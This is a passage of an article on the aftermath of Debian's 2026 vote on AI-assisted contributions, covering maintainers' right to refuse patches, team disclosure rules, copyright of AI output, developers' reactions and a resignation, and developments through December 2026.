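A sponsor can refuse because Debian cannot make a volunteer do any particular work. The constitution gives a maintainer who receives an AI-assisted patch nearly as much freedom to refuse it, although option 5, unlike option 6, does not mention that freedom.

Refusing a patch could still cause a dispute. If the patch fixes a serious bug and the maintainer objects only to the use of a model, the contributor could take the matter to the Technical Committee and cite Haber's statement that AI is not subject to "special rules". The committee would first have to decide whether the disagreement was technical. Meanwhile, someone might end the dispute by writing another fix.

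It is less clear whether teams may set their own disclosure rules. A team that maintains several hundred packages might require a label on every AI-assisted change. Debian does not require disclosure, but Haber did not rule out a team requiring it for its own packages.

A team that makes decisions for the whole project would have more trouble defending such a rule. If the people who check new packages rejected every package that lacked an AI declaration, they would in effect make disclosure compulsory for anyone adding software to Debian. Critics could cite the constitution, which forbids members to actively work against a properly made decision.

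### Clear licences without a view on copyright

Debian requires a licence for everything in its archive but takes no position on whether AI output is copyrightable. The two policies can coexist because Debian does not always need to know who owns a piece of code. It needs to know that people may use, change and distribute it. A court might reach any of these conclusions about the maintainer's 60-line patch:

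- Nobody owns the copyright, so anyone may copy and change the patch.
- The maintainer owns the copyright, so the free licence she chose is valid.
- The patch derives from someone else's code, so that person's licence applies.

Debian can distribute the patch if nobody owns it or if the maintainer does. Debian has a problem if the patch derives from code with an incompatible licence, and Haber leaves contributors to watch for this. Pogorelec wrote that most organisations never review AI-generated code for such risks, which means many contributors may have little experience with these reviews.

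The package's copyright file is more awkward, because it names the copyright holders. If the maintainer enters her own name for the patch, she is claiming copyright in it, and Debian has declined to take a position on whether such claims are valid. Her choice of licence may also have less effect than she intends. Some free licences require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code, but nobody can enforce that condition on a patch if it has no copyright holder.

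Slashdot readers disagreed about the legal risk. One wondered whether Debian had a backup plan if it turned out to violate copyright around the world. Another recalled the uncertainty caused by lawsuits over Linux and Java, but thought Debian would probably suffer less than GCC or the kernel because it might only have to remove some packages or patches.

Removing a whole package is easy, but removing the maintainer's patch requires identifying it, and she left no record of the model.

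### Regrets from Nussbaum and Haber

Nussbaum, a former Project Leader, had proposed option 2 and seconded option 5. After the count, he wrote to a Debian mailing list that he regretted the lack of any acknowledgement of "all the legitimate concerns around AI". He listed its environmental impact, uncertainty about copyright and licensing, the health of free software communities and the strain scrapers put on websites. Slashdot quoted the message without naming him, and Ludditus identified him as the author.

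He was right about three of the four, but Haber did discuss the unsettled legal questions about AI output. Adding the missing three would not have changed what contributors may do, but it would have shown critics of AI that Debian took their objections seriously.

Nussbaum also thought Debian had a lot of work to do to keep a place for the "very large minority" who had wanted a ban or at least official discouragement. The description is fair, since 154 of the 425 voters ranked the climate statement alone above the winner.

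Haber regretted losing contributors, although he thought Debian would have lost some whatever the result. He called the resolution a "mess" and hoped it would serve as a warning.

Another participant wanted the next discussion to separate models that people run on their own computers from cloud services. The participant thought local models would give people more control over the training data and over how free the software is. Nussbaum had doubted in February that a resolution should make this distinction. Running a model locally does not reveal its training data, so the benefit for licensing depends on whether the model's makers publish that data.

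### The case for the result

Few developers seem to have defended the result publicly after the count. The reasons for supporting it come mostly from what developers wrote beforehand and from the adopted statement.

Haber had argued that AI could save volunteers time, and Aigars Mahinovs saw no need for special rules about it. From their point of view, the lack of a new check is an advantage, because careful developers can use a model without extra paperwork and colleagues who dislike the tools don't have to use them.

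Others supported permission to use LLMs without admiring the industry behind them. Two days before voting closed, Hertzog wrote that developers try to respect people who think differently, and that Debian is strong because they are willing to look for a solution most of them can accept. He preferred other permissive proposals to Haber's option 5, but option 5 comes closer than those proposals to being such a solution, since more voters ranked it above "None of the above" than any other proposal.

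Wouter Verhelst found the debates about LLMs "somewhat disheartening". In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, he wrote that most of them seemed to treat the technology as simply good or bad, while his own feelings were more complicated. He did not endorse option 5, but his view that the current harms are not inherent in LLMs supports a position that Debian can revise if the technology or the companies change.

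It's FOSS expected young programmers to rely heavily on AI and predicted that projects that refused it would struggle to find contributors. It compared this with the Linux kernel's acceptance of the programming language Rust, which many younger developers prefer to C. The comparison is imperfect because programmers who choose Rust still have to learn it, whereas Geiger worried that newcomers who relied on LLMs would never learn packaging.

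### Hess on simpler packaging

In *Debian and the sirens*, written before the result and published afterwards, Joey Hess feared that LLMs would make Debian even less likely to simplify its packaging, an objection that had played little part in the campaign. Hess, who said an LLM had largely generated the text of option 5, is a former developer who left Debian because he thought it had become too slow to change.

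Hess's example was debhelper, a set of tools he created. When he joined Debian, the file with a package's build instructions was long and repetitive, and maintainers often copied one from another package and adapted it. Debhelper first replaced the repetitive code with standard commands, then removed nearly all of those too. Only three unnecessary lines remained, to satisfy what he considered a legalistic reading of Debian's policy. He wrote that with an LLM thirty years ago, he might have generated the complicated files and never simplified them.

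Hess had a similar worry about programs that depend on many small libraries. Guix, a newer distribution, has a tool that can automatically import a program's dependencies from the package collections of a dozen programming languages, and the results are generally good enough to use. He thought Debian's policies made this hard to do with an ordinary program. He worried that if developers used LLMs instead, Debian would depend on proprietary software and people would still have to do tedious work alongside it.

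The argument about incentives is plausible, since people have less reason to remove a chore once a machine does it for them. But in Hess's own example, Debian kept the last three lines because of its policy, long before LLMs were available, even though he thought removing them from thousands of packages would have had a large benefit. LLMs could make such a change easier to carry out, but developers would still have to agree to it. Open-weight models would reduce the dependence on proprietary software if they were good enough for the work.

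Hess wrote that he would soon be leaving Debian if he had not already left. But he respected that the project faced a choice that might have no right answer, and he expected individuals to keep deciding what they would do and accept.

### A resignation

Antoine Le Gonidec left Debian the day after voting closed. He had seconded both proposed bans, Ian Jackson's option 3 and the climate statement. Debian (2026) recorded his request for emeritus status, which is for retired developers, at 06:29 on 29 August. Pierre-Elliott Bécue, who had proposed option 4, approved the request less than five hours later.

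Le Gonidec regarded LLMs as a technology backed by fascists, and neutrality towards them as "active collaboration". It's FOSS quoted him as "no longer willing to be seen as a part of Debian". In the longer message that Ludditus reproduced, he called option 5 the most pro-LLM proposal on the ballot and said he had learned all he needed to know about his former colleagues from its victory. That is a harsh conclusion to draw from a ranked vote in which 213 people found a ban on AI output acceptable. He did not expect other developers to follow him.

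Some users were angry too. When It's FOSS shared the news on X, people replied with names such as "Slopian" and "debAIn", and some talked of moving to BSD, another family of free operating systems. One Slashdot reader wanted Debian to resist AI in its own code but cared less about packaging, where the reader thought AI could succeed. Geiger had used packaging as his main example of work that LLMs do badly.

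### From September to December 2026

There is little public evidence of what happened after the vote. In September, Debian listed the LLM resolution as its most recent decided vote, with no other resolution under discussion. As of early December 2026, there were no known reports of Debian teams adopting their own AI rules, of a follow-up resolution or of further resignations over the vote. No other project is known to have cited the decision in its own policy, although It's FOSS had expected it to set a precedent.

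There are also no known reports of disputes over undisclosed AI work. This is weak evidence that contributors have used the tools well, because a sponsor or maintainer may never learn that a model wrote a patch.
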